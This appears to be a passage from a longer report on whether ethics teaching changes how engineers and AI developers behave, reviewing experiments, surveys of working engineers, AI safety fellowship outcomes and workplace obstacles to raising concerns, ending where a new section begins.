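Comparing graduates who had to study ethics with graduates who didn't can only suggest what the teaching changed, because the two groups differ in other ways too. An experiment can give stronger evidence. Suppose a university wants to know whether a course would have led the engineer with the appointment line to split her error rate by accent. It should choose at random who takes the course, so that people who already care about fairness are about equally common in both groups. It should then have everyone build a real or realistic system, because ticking "I would check" on a survey takes neither skill nor time. The task should come weeks or months after the course and look like ordinary work, since the doubt is whether people apply what they learned outside the classroom. The people who score the systems should not know who took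 the course, because their hopes for the result could bias the scores.

The main experiments on software and AI developers have tested things given to them at the moment they decide, such as a reminder, a code of ethics on the screen or a form attached to a dataset. A course tries to change the engineer, who then has to remember it in a job where ethics may never come up. A company can quickly adopt a reminder that works, but whether or not it works isn't evidence about the effect of a semester of ethics.

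### A code of ethics beside the dilemma

The computing society ACM intends its code of ethics to be a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it serves that purpose. They wrote 11 vignettes, basing seven on dilemmas that programmers had posted on an online forum and adapting four from an older study of business students. The participants were 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

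All participants imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. About half, chosen at random, read that the ACM code was central to the company's culture and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. The rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards. For each vignette, participants picked one of two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any vignette, for either students or professionals. Excluding the students who had barely looked at the background material didn't change this result.

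One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only while regulators were testing them. By the published counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the ethics code (43 percent) would have built the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it (38 percent). The margin of error on that difference is about 19 points, so the ethics code could have done anything from lowering the share by 13 points to raising it by 24. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that more participants might have revealed an effect. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but a large one would probably have shown up in at least one of the 11 vignettes.

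The comparison group had just read that their employer cared about ethics, which is itself a reminder. The experiment therefore tests only what the text of a code adds to a general appeal, which seems to be very little. It measured participants' intentions minutes after they saw the code, and did not test a course in which students spend weeks applying it. In other fields, several experiments found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, while others found no effect.

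A side result is more encouraging for teachers who use cases. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when the questionnaire asked whether they recognized any news stories. None of them would have built the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 (p = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may make better decisions when they can connect them to a notorious case. That is plausible, but the study didn't assign students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already have been more concerned about ethics. Knowing about the scandal also gives away the answer to that vignette, and it might not help with an appointment line that has never been in the news.

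### Better data, a reminder and technical advice

In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured what programmers built rather than what they said they would do. About 400 people wrote software to predict math ability from biographical details on a job application. Roughly four in five were taking a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was graded homework. The others were freelancers with an average of almost four years' experience.

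Each program then predicted scores for 20,000 people whose real results on an international skills test the researchers already had. The researchers also tested the programs on pairs of applicants who differed only in gender. Nobody had to judge whether a program looked fair, so a scorer's hopes could have had little effect on the result.

The researchers randomly assigned each programmer to one of four groups:

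- **Biased data:** a training sample that left people out in a realistic way. This was the comparison group.
- **Better data:** a sample without that problem.
- **Biased data and a reminder:** a short, nontechnical note that algorithms can be biased.
- **Biased data, the reminder and advice:** a jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

The experiment's public registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019), also titled *Biased Programmers?*, describes the biased sample as people who fit stereotypes about who is good at math. The researchers also varied the accuracy students needed to pass and the extra credit they could earn.

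Data was the main cause of biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from programmers working longer and responding more to incentives, presumably because they expected extra work to improve their predictions more.

The reminder made predictions more accurate mainly by making them less scattered. Suppose, for example, that a woman's true score is 270, and the programs' predictions for her average 260 with a standard deviation of 20. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, or 10² + 20² = 500. If a reminder leads programmers to work more carefully and the standard deviation falls to 15, the error drops to 10² + 15² = 325, but the predictions still underrate her by 10 points on average. Similarly, a reminder might lower the appointment line's overall error rate while doing little for the callers the line fails most often.

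Programmers who understood the technical advice reduced the bias in their programs. But most did not follow it, and the group that received it produced worse programs than the group that received only the reminder. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had warned in the registration that programmers might misunderstand the techniques, ignore them or apply them incorrectly.

This may be the experiment's most useful finding for educators, because a course can provide things the paper lacked, such as practice, feedback and somebody to ask. But it is only indirect evidence that a course would help, because the researchers assigned the advice at random and could not control who understood it. The programmers who understood it may simply have been better at the job.

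Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minority programmers or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote fairer code. Programmers' attitudes may therefore matter less than good data and the skill to repair bad data. Gender diversity did help when the predictions of different programs were averaged. Two men's programs tended to make similar errors, so averaging their predictions canceled out fewer errors than averaging a man's with a woman's.

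The four-page summary of the experiment gives the direction of these effects but not their size or margin of error, so it is hard to tell how much a reminder helps. Its numbers are also slightly inconsistent, since it describes 60 freelancers as 20 percent of about 400 people, when they would be about 15 percent. The researchers had planned to recruit 464 programmers, including 200 freelancers.

The grading also gave programmers an unusual incentive to make their programs fair. According to the registration, the researchers would score every program on a representative population, so a programmer who corrected the bias could expect a better grade or a bonus. The engineer with the appointment line has no such incentive, because her system already meets its target of 8 percent and repairing it would only take up her time.

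### Documents and stories used during the work

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested datasheets, which are standard documents that describe where a dataset came from, what it contains and how people should use it. She recruited 23 people who worked with machine learning, eight of them students, and had them think aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned a project. In the project, a jewelry chain wanted software to detect faces in its stores, and later to recognize repeat offenders and suspicious behavior.

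Boyd supplied 171 sample photos, deliberately chosen so that 71 percent showed men and 89 percent showed people who appeared to be white, which could make a model less accurate for everyone else. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet that described the imbalance and noted that the people in the photos might not have agreed to this use. Boyd asked about ethics only at the end of an interview after the task.

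| When participants first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet (11) | Without one (12) |
|---|---|---|
| While working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The difference in the first row is promising but uncertain. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about one time in five (p = 0.22 on Fisher's exact test). An effect is more believable because four of the seven people who raised an issue had the datasheet on their screen when they first did so, and without those four the groups would look much alike.

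Boyd coded the recordings herself while watching the participants' screens, so she could see who had a datasheet. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing may have been on participants' minds. Those concerns would have affected both groups, but they may have made ethical issues easier to notice than usual.

One participant joked through much of the document, repeating "don't care," until reaching a question about whether anyone had analyzed the project's impact on the people in the photos. The answer was no, and the participant said, "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." A form can evidently interrupt someone's concentration on the technical task.

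However, noticing a problem did not settle what participants thought the store should do. Another person with a datasheet argued that missing a thief was worse than wrongly flagging a customer. A participant without one worried about what could happen if the store called the police on the wrong person. In Rest's terms, the datasheet may help people notice a problem, but these two still had to judge for themselves what was right.

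A document also has to reach people who would rather not read it. The only participant in the datasheet group who didn't open it was also the only one in the study who never mentioned an ethical issue. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, saw something similar at a technology organization, where a data scientist filled in a design template but skipped its sections on fairness and validation. (RAI stands for responsible AI.)

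Their remedy was "sticky stories," in which a language model describes a surprising and severe harm that the reader's own system might cause. In one, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible elevator because hardly anyone uses it, until the elevator breaks down and traps the disabled employee who relies on it.

The researchers tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special commitment to responsible AI. Those who saw sticky stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who saw ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. These ratios are impressive, but a fivefold increase could mean going from one new category to five. The task also told the practitioners to look for harms, and identifying more of them changes a system only if someone acts on the findings.

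Prompts can also influence people who use AI systems. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a one-day laboratory experiment in which non-experts decided whether to grant parole, with and without an AI's recommendation. A visual explanation of the AI's overall bias made their decisions fairer. This suggests that information about bias can affect a decision when people receive it at the right moment, but the participants did not have to find the bias themselves or fix the system.

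### A class that changed what students bought

Philosophers have tested whether an ordinary ethics class affects students' later behavior, though they studied lunch choices rather than software design. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, divided 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article arguing that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a video at home. The other did the same with an article on giving to charity.

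The researchers later obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of these students, who did not know that anyone would examine their purchases. They looked mainly at purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals. In the meat group, the share of these purchases containing meat fell from 52 percent before the class to 45 percent afterwards (a fall of between 3 and 10 points, given the margin of error). In the charity group, it stayed at 52 percent. Many students seem to have cut back a little, and only one appears to have become a vegetarian.

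The study has some good safeguards. The programmer who matched receipts to students did not know who had taken which class. Before the study, Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect, while his two coauthors expected one.

However, the assignment was only partly random. In the spring, enrollment placed many students in sections more or less by chance, but the researchers could not arrange this in the fall. Teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and everyone who taught the meat sections was a vegetarian. A second measure also did not show an effect. Students received a $10 voucher for one restaurant, and 10 percent in each group used it on something without meat. The margin of error on the difference was about six percentage points.

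A follow-up by the same three researchers, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), addressed some of these doubts. They registered their main tests in advance and used teaching assistants with a variety of diets. Meat fell from 51 to 42 percent of the larger purchases among 113 students who took the class, and went from 52 to 53 percent among 226 who did not. This comparison group was not random either. Students of non-vegetarian assistants cut back about as much as students of vegetarians, so the assistants' example was probably not the main cause.

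The effect of reading and discussion alone is less certain. Half of the sections also watched a film with graphic footage from factory farms, and meat's share of their students' larger purchases fell from 51 to 37 percent. In the other sections, it fell from 50 to 47 percent, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). When the researchers also counted small purchases, meat's share in the sections without the film fell from 30 to 25 percent (p = 0.047).

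It is also unclear how long such changes last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues saw no fading in the first study, but most of their data covered only the weeks after the class. They planned to follow the second set of students for longer, but the pandemic intervened. They also describe an experiment by Jalil and others at Occidental College, in which 215 economics students learned about either economic inequality or meat's effects on climate and health. Among the students who learned about meat, the share of meals with meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

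### What carries over to engineering

These studies show that a single ethics class can change choices that nobody is grading, which refutes the most pessimistic view, that students learn ethics for the exam and then behave exactly as before. This matters for AI ethics training because the experiments on developers did not test whether a class has this effect.

| Experiment | What participants received | What the researchers measured | When |
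|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara and colleagues | A code | Stated choices in vignettes | Minutes later |
| Cowgill and colleagues | Better data, a reminder or technical advice | Bias and accuracy of programs | During the same assignment |
| Boyd | A tool: the datasheet | Ethical issues raised while planning | During the task |
| Nahar and colleagues | A tool: sticky stories | Time spent and harms identified | During the task |
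| Schwitzgebel and colleagues | A class | Purchases | Over the following weeks |

But it is easier for a class to change what students buy for lunch than how engineers decide whether to release software. The student can see that a burger contains meat, whereas the engineer sees an error rate of 6.5 percent and has to suspect a problem that the figure doesn't show. The student chooses alone, several times a week, and buying the cheese sandwich has no consequences for her at work. The engineer may face her decision only once, in a team and against a deadline. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose to study meat partly because the choice is easy to recognize and act on, and because most philosophers who write about it agree on which choice is better. Engineers often don't agree on whether to release a system.

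Ethics teaching can also backfire. Students who took the charity class were less inclined than those who had studied meat to say they would avoid spending a lot on luxuries (−0.33 against 0.04 on a scale from −3 to 3). The charity students may have resented the challenge or realized how much they would have to give up. An engineering course that makes responsibility sound like endless sacrifice could have the same effect.

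The lesson for course designers is probably to teach some decisions that, like choosing lunch from a menu, come up often and at a clear moment. A rule such as "never report an error rate without splitting it by group" applies whenever a graduate tests a model, while "care about fairness" gives her no obvious moment to act. Following the rule would also leave a trace in her code that researchers could count, as they counted burgers.

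### Whether awareness predicts behavior

The receipts also show that students' opinions poorly predicted what they bought. After the first meat class, agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical had a correlation of only −0.13 with the share of students' purchases that contained meat, which accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation. Even a stated plan to choose other food had a correlation of −0.22, or about 5 percent of the variation. A survey would have detected the change in opinions, but it would have poorly predicted which students were buying less meat.

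There is less evidence on engineering students, and it mostly concerns cheating. Bairaktarova and Woodcock (2016), in *Engineering Student's Ethical Awareness and Behavior*, argue that nobody had shown that awareness leads to ethical behavior, and they found little research linking even moral reasoning to conduct. In one study they cite, people who scored low on moral judgment cheated more and sooner than high scorers, but the high scorers also cheated when the temptation was strong enough. That fits the modest link between judgment and behavior that Pappas and Berne describe.

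Harding and colleagues, whose two-year survey found more cheating alongside better reasoning, have also tried to predict which engineering students cheat on tests. Besides moral reasoning, their model included whether students had cheated in high school, whether they felt morally obligated not to cheat, and how much control they thought they had over their own behavior. The model relied on students to report their own cheating, so students who lied would weaken its predictions.

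Bairaktarova and Woodcock propose that courses should also work on students' attitudes, their sense of professional obligation, whether they expect support from other people, and whether they feel able to act. This is sensible, particularly for an engineer who expects her manager to say no, but it is untested. In the survey behind *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, people with computing ethics training rated their personal effectiveness higher (standardized coefficient 0.30). Training was much more strongly associated with this rating than with valuing ethics training. However, the survey did not observe whether people with training were actually more effective.

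### A test that a university could run

The methods for testing a course already exist. An instructor could randomly assign the discussion sections of a large machine-learning class to spend two weeks on either fairness testing or privacy. A month later, every student would get the same homework, with a dataset like Cowgill's and no mention of ethics. A grader who did not know which topic each student had studied would count how many students checked errors by group, and a program would measure the bias in what they built. The sections could then swap topics so that every student covered both.

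If 30 percent of students would check errors by group without the course and 45 percent would after taking it, such a study would need about 160 students in each arm for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if students in the same section influenced one another. The Columbia course in Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's plan had 264 students, so two semesters might be enough.

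Giving half of each group a datasheet with the homework would also test whether a course teaches people to look for problems without a datasheet or mainly teaches them to read one when they have it. This would require even more students. If the course mainly taught people to read datasheets, graduates would need employers who supply them.

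## What practising engineers do years after their training

No experiment on ethics teaching has followed engineers for as long as ten years. The main evidence comes from American surveys, which ask working engineers what training they remember and what they have done since. Homework set a month after a class can show whether students still check error rates by group, but their future users need them to do it ten years later, in a job where nobody has assigned it.

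### A representative survey

The most important of these surveys is *Learning to prioritize the public good* (2024) by Cech and Finelli, who teach the Michigan elective on public welfare. They asked a representative sample of practicing engineers in the United States whether they had ever been trained in their public welfare responsibilities, and whether that training came from engineering classes, other parts of college, a workplace or a professional society. Nearly a third said they had never had any. In the University of Michigan's *Educating People-First Engineers* (2024), Cech adds that only about a third had received this training in their undergraduate engineering programs.

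Engineers who had this training in engineering classes were more likely to understand their duty to protect public health and safety, to think that social consequences mattered in their own jobs, to have noticed ethical issues at work, and to have done something about an issue that concerned them. Cech and a doctoral student report in The Conversation's *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?* that, among more than 500 employed engineers, those with formal training in school were 30 percent more likely than those without it to have noticed an ethical issue, and 52 percent more likely to have taken action.

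Both figures are relative, so the gaps in percentage points may be modest. For example, if 25 percent of untrained engineers had noticed an issue, about 32 percent of trained engineers would have. Much of the difference in action may also come from the difference in noticing, since people rarely act on a problem they haven't seen. If both figures describe all the engineers in each group, trained engineers who noticed an issue were only about 17 percent more likely to act than untrained engineers who noticed one (1.52 ÷ 1.30 = 1.17).

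What engineers count as an ethical issue depends heavily on who asks and how. Over a quarter of the engineers in this survey had faced a concerning ethical situation at work, and 17 percent had faced one that made them think about leaving. In a 2020 interview study by Adams, nearly three-quarters of engineers had witnessed or been involved in an ethical dilemma during their careers. Training may therefore change what engineers call an ethical issue as well as how many they spot.

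Training outside engineering classes had relatively little connection with any of these outcomes. Cech's explanation is that students learn from a class in their own major that the subject is part of the job, whereas companies have reasons not to offer training that would lead engineers to question the company's work. Many engineers also never join a professional society. In their later account of the Michigan course, she and Finelli write that graduates are unlikely to receive effective training after university. That conclusion assumes that the engineering classes caused the differences.

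### A boss who falsifies data

An earlier survey gave engineers an invented dilemma, so they all responded to much the same situation. *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning* (2022), by Cech, Finelli and two colleagues, reports the responses of 120 engineers recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. On average, the engineers had finished their highest degree about nine years earlier. In answer to yes-or-no questions about their undergraduate education, 32 percent remembered formal training in ethical responsibilities, 29 percent in the societal consequences of engineering design, and 19 percent in responsibilities to public welfare.

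The engineers then imagined working on a phone camera that unlocks the phone by recognizing its owner's face. They discover that their boss is falsifying data to make the division look better, and nobody else knows. The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four versions, in which the false data concerned:

- the toxicity of the camera's materials
- whether the scanner works equally well on light and dark skin
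- whether the camera complies with the Americans with Disabilities Act
- how many reports of sexual harassment the division has had

Each engineer rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the difference in ratings between engineers who remembered each kind of training and those who didn't, adjusted for gender, race, birthplace, highest degree, years since that degree and the version they read. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

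| Statement | Ethical responsibilities | Public welfare | Societal consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issue is irrelevant to my work | −1.00* | −0.86* | −0.76* |
| This happens all the time in organizations | −0.42 | −0.53 | −0.55* |
| Reporting it would be outside my comfort zone | −0.14 | −0.47 | −0.37 |
| My colleagues might respect me less if I reported it | −0.03 | −0.50 | −0.14 |

The first row is hard to attribute to chance. A full point is a big difference on a five-point scale, and engineers who think a falsified test is none of their business are unlikely to report it. The bottom two rows, which come closest to measuring conduct, are much less certain. None of those six differences is statistically significant at the usual threshold, although the paper's abstract presents lower discomfort and less worry about colleagues as findings. Only about 23 people remembered training in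 public welfare, so the estimates in that column are especially rough. One engineer could remember all three topics, so the columns overlap and shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

The random assignment supports conclusions only about the four versions of the dilemma. Engineers who read about harassment data agreed more strongly than those who read about toxic materials that reporting was outside their comfort zone (by 0.97 points). The disability version also raised discomfort (by 0.64 points), while the skin-tone version made no significant difference. Because the versions were assigned at random, they probably caused these differences. Ethics training was not assigned at random. Whether engineers reported having had it depended on their college, choice of courses and memory, so randomizing the dilemmas cannot show whether training caused any differences between engineers.

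The order of the questions may also have led the engineers to express more concern for public welfare. They reached the dilemma at the end of the survey, after answering questions about their training, and someone who has just claimed to know about public welfare has a reason to sound concerned about it.

### How self-selection can imitate an effect

A made-up example shows how much self-selection can distort a comparison between engineers who took ethics training and those who did not. In a population of 1,000 engineers, half are conscientious. Seventy percent of the conscientious engineers took ethics training, compared with 30 percent of the others. Each engineer meets one problem. The conscientious engineers report 60 percent of their problems and the others report 30 percent, whether or not they took the training.

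| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious engineers | 350, of whom 210 report | 150, of whom 90 report |
| Other engineers | 150, of whom 45 report | 350, of whom 105 report |
| **All engineers** | **500, of whom 255 report (51%)** | **500, of whom 195 report (39%)** |

The trained engineers are 12 percentage points (31 percent in relative terms) more likely to report a problem, even though the training had no effect. This is close to the real survey's figure for noticing issues.

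Comparing equally conscientious engineers would make the gap disappear, because 60 percent of conscientious engineers report with or without training. But this requires a measure of conscientiousness from before the training, which surveys of working engineers seldom have. Adjusting for gender, race and years since graduation helps only to the extent that they correlate with conscientiousness.

Memory can have the same effect as choice, as it may have had in Frye and Streiner's survey of first-year students. Every accredited American engineering degree has to cover ethical responsibilities, yet only about a third of engineers recall training in public welfare from their undergraduate programs. Some of the others attended unaccredited programs, studied under older rules, or learned a code of ethics that didn't explicitly mention the public. Others presumably took the class and forgot it. Forgetting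 can also hide a real effect, since an engineer who learned the lesson but forgot where she learned it counts as untrained.

### Reasons to think some of the effect is real

Self-selection would have to be stronger to explain the 52 percent difference in taking action. With the same reporting rates as in the example, about 81 percent of conscientious engineers and only 19 percent of the others would have to end up in the trained group. Such a large gap seems unlikely because many American students have no choice about their ethics teaching. Engineering students, for example, often get it in a required course. Choice of college and differences in what engineers remember could still make the conscientious ones more likely to be in the trained group, though probably not by so much.

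Comparing places of training also helps test whether self-selection explains the link between training and conduct. Joining a professional society and attending its ethics sessions is about as voluntary as training gets, so if the link existed only because conscientious people seek out training, it should be strongest there. Cech and Finelli found a comparatively weak one. The weak link for workplace training is harder for defenders of ethics training to explain. Employers often make this training compulsory, which reduces self-selection, so a skeptic could argue that the result shows what training achieves when people don't choose it. Cech would reply that corporate courses teach different things, and the survey can't show which explanation is right.

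In studies other than the surveys, the lessons on meat changed what students bought when they didn't know anyone was looking, and the Virginia students who rehearsed raising a concern made better plans for doing so. It would be a little strange if such teaching had no effect on any working engineer. As noted earlier, students' concern for the public falls during their degrees and does not recover at work, which also suggests that working as an engineer does not restore it by itself.

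A modest real effect therefore seems more likely than none. Its size is anyone's guess, and 30 and 52 percent are probably too high.

### When a sharper conscience looks like worse conduct

Mazzola, Roy and Edwards (2026), in *Association between a graduate-level ethics course and engineering students’ priorities, ethical awareness*, surveyed 65 people who had taken "Engineering Ethics and the Public," a graduate elective at Virginia Tech, one to twelve years earlier. The comparison group was 68 people from the university's environmental and water engineering program who had not taken the course.

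The course uses the lead-in-water crises in Washington, DC, and Flint, Michigan, which its instructors helped expose. In its best-remembered exercise, students play officials at a press conference about the Washington crisis. They know what the agencies knew in early 2004, and the instructors ask them the questions that politicians and the public asked at the time. A student can admit the failure, deflect the blame or cover for a colleague at another agency who may return the favor. Afterwards the class watches recordings of the real officials, and students are often surprised at how similar their own answers were. Sixty percent of alumni chose this three-to-five-hour exercise as one of the two most meaningful assignments, slightly ahead of a semester-long project that takes about 40 hours.

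Alumni of the course gave higher priority to dealing with people whose lives their work may affect, typically ranking it fourth of nine career criteria, while the comparison group ranked it sixth. The two groups did not differ in how they ranked "ethical behavior." Among those with professional experience, 53 percent of alumni had faced an ethical dilemma at work, compared with 38 percent of the comparison group, even though the alumni had worked for fewer years on average. The groups were small, so this gap could be due to chance.

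The most striking result is that 35 percent of the course's alumni admitted to having knowingly behaved unethically, compared with 13 percent of the comparison group. After adjustment for gender, experience, degree and year of enrollment, the difference was 23 points, with an uncertainty range of about 9 to 39 points. Mazzola and colleagues think the alumni may have become readier to recognize and admit minor wrongdoing, but they concede that hearing about so much misconduct could have made it seem normal. Either effect could produce this result, so it doesn't show whether the course sharpened or dulled the alumni's consciences.

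The same ambiguity affects opinions about other engineers. The Virginia Tech alumni typically thought that 25 percent of people in their field were unethical, compared with 15 percent in the comparison group, and one proposed explanation is heightened awareness. In the phone camera survey, trained engineers were less inclined to agree that such things happen all the time, which Cech and Finelli took as a sign that they were not dismissing the problem. Each reading is reasonable on its own, but if seeing more misconduct and seeing less are both treated as evidence that training works, answers to this kind of question can't show that it doesn't.

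Self-selection is an obvious problem with an elective whose title mentions ethics and the public, and Mazzola and colleagues say they therefore cannot credit the course with the differences. Forty percent of the invited alumni replied, versus 21 percent of the comparison group. The researchers made about 45 comparisons without choosing the main ones in advance. Mazzola had taken the course and answered the survey before he joined the research team.

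In the study, the difference in priorities was concentrated among people who enrolled in 2018–20, at most about four years before the survey, and was small among those who enrolled earlier. The effects of the course may fade with time or because of experience at work. But the difference may also reflect changes the instructors made to the course in 2018, when they added material on unethical science in Nazi Germany and Mao's China and on the Tuskegee syphilis study.

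### Tests run and faults found

Records of what engineers did would avoid much of this ambiguity. A company could count the tests they ran, the faults they reported, the releases they delayed and the incidents that followed. No published study seems to link ethics training to records like these, in AI or in older branches of engineering.

Research on AI companies relies mostly on what practitioners say. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies that used interviews, surveys, workshops and similar methods, and lists limited training among the substantial barriers practitioners face. A recent survey by Evans and Maris (described by Prégent and Grinbaum) found that professionals had particular difficulty turning ethics requirements into design measures. These findings are good reasons to want better training, but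 they don't show that engineers who get it build safer systems.

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) surveyed product managers who work with generative AI. It found that 42.6 percent of respondents had taken training in ethical or responsible AI, and 30.0 percent had tested for fairness or bias. These totals don't show whether trained respondents were more likely to test, since all of the testers could have been trained, or none. A table of who did both would be more useful, though self-selection would still affect the comparison. The survey also counts the training itself as a responsible practice, so a company can look more responsible without changing a product.

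Practice is easier to study in software security, because researchers can inspect the code. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) summarizes a laboratory study in which Naiakshina and colleagues asked 20 students to write code for storing passwords. They told half to store the passwords securely, and told the others that the study was about the usability of a programming tool. Students who understood the security concepts did not always produce secure code. In a follow-up, years of experience with the programming language made no significant difference to security.

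Being told to look for a problem seems to matter more. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), prompting developers to search for a security problem had a significant effect on whether they detected one. Boyd's datasheets may have helped people in the same way.

Security researchers don't yet know how much training carries over into daily work. *Awareness of Secure Coding Guidelines in the Industry* (2021) found very few empirical results on whether developers comply with secure coding guidelines. Compliance is little studied even though researchers can check code for security flaws, so it is unsurprising that research on ethics is further behind.

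### A better test in China and Europe

Comparable surveys of working engineers in China and Europe are hard to find. The closest European evidence is the follow-up to the emergency drills at two British companies, but those drills were workplace exercises rather than part of a degree.

This is a missed opportunity, because China's rules would make a better test than the American surveys. Engineering ethics became compulsory for professional master's degrees in 2018 but not for academic ones. Researchers could survey people with each type of degree who graduated before and after the change, say three years after they started work. Suppose the share who had reported a safety concern rose from 20 to 27 percent among professional graduates, and from 20 to 22 percent among academic ones. The two-point rise among academic graduates would reflect other changes in Chinese engineering, and the additional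 five points among professional graduates would be a fair estimate of the rule's effect. Students did not choose whether they came before or after the 2018 change, so the earlier and later graduates should be about equally conscientious.

The comparison would understate the rule's effect, because Beijing Institute of Technology and some other universities already required the course and some academic students take it too. Chinese engineers might also be wary of answering survey questions about faults they had reported. TU Berlin's 12-credit requirement could support a similar study once enough students have graduated under it.

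### Careers in AI safety

AI safety training programs do track their graduates, and usually measure their success by how many get a job in AI safety. Unlike university ethics courses, these programs teach technical skills, such as testing language models for dangerous behavior, mostly to people who already want a career in the field.

ARENA, a five-week course in London, shows why that number is hard to interpret. Its mid-2026 round received 571 applications, and 26 people completed the course. One of the two main selection criteria was how likely applicants were to pursue AI safety instead of general AI development. Six participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up by the end, but ARENA reports that all six had their offers before the course began. Another six were being considered for jobs, and two of those openings came about because they were at ARENA. Participants' ratings of their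 own skill at evaluating language models rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10, which is encouraging but self-reported.

MATS, a larger research fellowship, says that about 80 percent of its alumni, out of 446 fellows over four years, now work in AI safety or security. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* reports a similar preliminary share for more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships. About a third of those people came from MATS, so the second figure only partly corroborates the first.

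A 2025 survey of MATS alumni drew 123 replies, and MATS warns in its analysis that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. The analysis also gives inconsistent figures for the share working at AI safety organizations, with 50 to 80 percent or more in the summary but between 83 and 100 percent for each cohort in the table. Asked how the fellowship had helped them, 32 alumni mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

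A fellowship can help someone get hired, through a line on her résumé and a reference, without changing how she works. Counting the jobs former fellows hold doesn't measure whether they check a model's failures by group or tell anyone about a bad result, and people with the same job title may differ completely in this. The count also leaves out what would have happened without the fellowship. MATS made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, and people who can get through that selection have good job prospects anyway. Even when a fellowship gets someone a job, the employer might otherwise have hired an equally careful person.

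*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 audit of 17 such programs, found that none had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomized trial. Programs that considered what would have happened without them only asked their participants. At least $70 million has gone into the field, and programs with many more applicants than places are unusually well placed to evaluate their effects better. ARENA could choose by lottery among the applicants it finds hardest to separate. A year later, it could pay both those admitted and those rejected by the lottery to review the same flawed model, and count how many in each group found and reported the flaw.

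## How the workplace helps or blocks what engineers learned

An engineer can learn to find a fault, but her company may still release the product. Suppose the engineer with the appointment line splits her error rate on Tuesday and sees the 20 percent. Before Friday, she has to tell someone, the team has to write the problem down, someone with authority has to decide what to do, and someone has to carry out the decision. The response can stall at any of these steps.

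### One concern, from Tuesday to Friday

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 industry studies and found that people who check for bias often have to work within product teams' schedules and budgets, which leaves time for only a superficial look. It also matters whose job the check is. In studies before 2023, fairness testing was mostly done by individual enthusiasts or in reaction to bad publicity. Studies since then describe more companies with routine tests.

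Engineers who raise ethical concerns at work can put their jobs or careers at risk. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. Many felt they couldn't afford to lose their jobs, especially if they had families to support. Immigrants on employer-sponsored visas may have to leave the country if they lose a job and can't quickly find another. After one interviewee raised a concern, a director told them their career in the aid sector was more or less over. Both hostile and friendly managers discouraged people from speaking up.

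A spoken warning is also easy to lose. Deng and colleagues found that teams often don't know who is responsible for documentation, and models can change faster than people update their documentation. Some companies now count good documentation toward employees' performance targets, which gives even engineers who don't care about documentation a reason to write it.

Whether a company acts on an engineer's concern depends heavily on how much of its business the concern calls into question. One of Widder's interviewees reported a safety bug in software for construction cranes. Crane accidents had been in the news, so the company investigated thoroughly and found a data entry error. In another case, a client wanted software to round down property coordinates, which could have wrongly denied people flood insurance. The same man suggested adding a third answer, "maybe," for properties near the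 boundary. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

Managers may reject a solution even when they agree there is a problem. Another interviewee objected to an app that would track employees through their own phones, and proposed turning off the tracking when employees left the work site. His manager agreed about the privacy problem but rejected the change because it was too much work.

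Some engineers did get results. One, worried about a project to identify people from their faces, argued that the team was too understaffed for it and persuaded his managers to settle for checking whether two pictures showed the same person. Another refused to work on a rushed update to hospital software and told his manager to write him up or fire him, and management reconsidered. The appointment line would probably need a practical argument like the first engineer's, because a system that meets its 8 percent target doesn't look broken. She could point out that callers who can't get through will ring the reception desk instead, which costs money.

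### How often concerns get through

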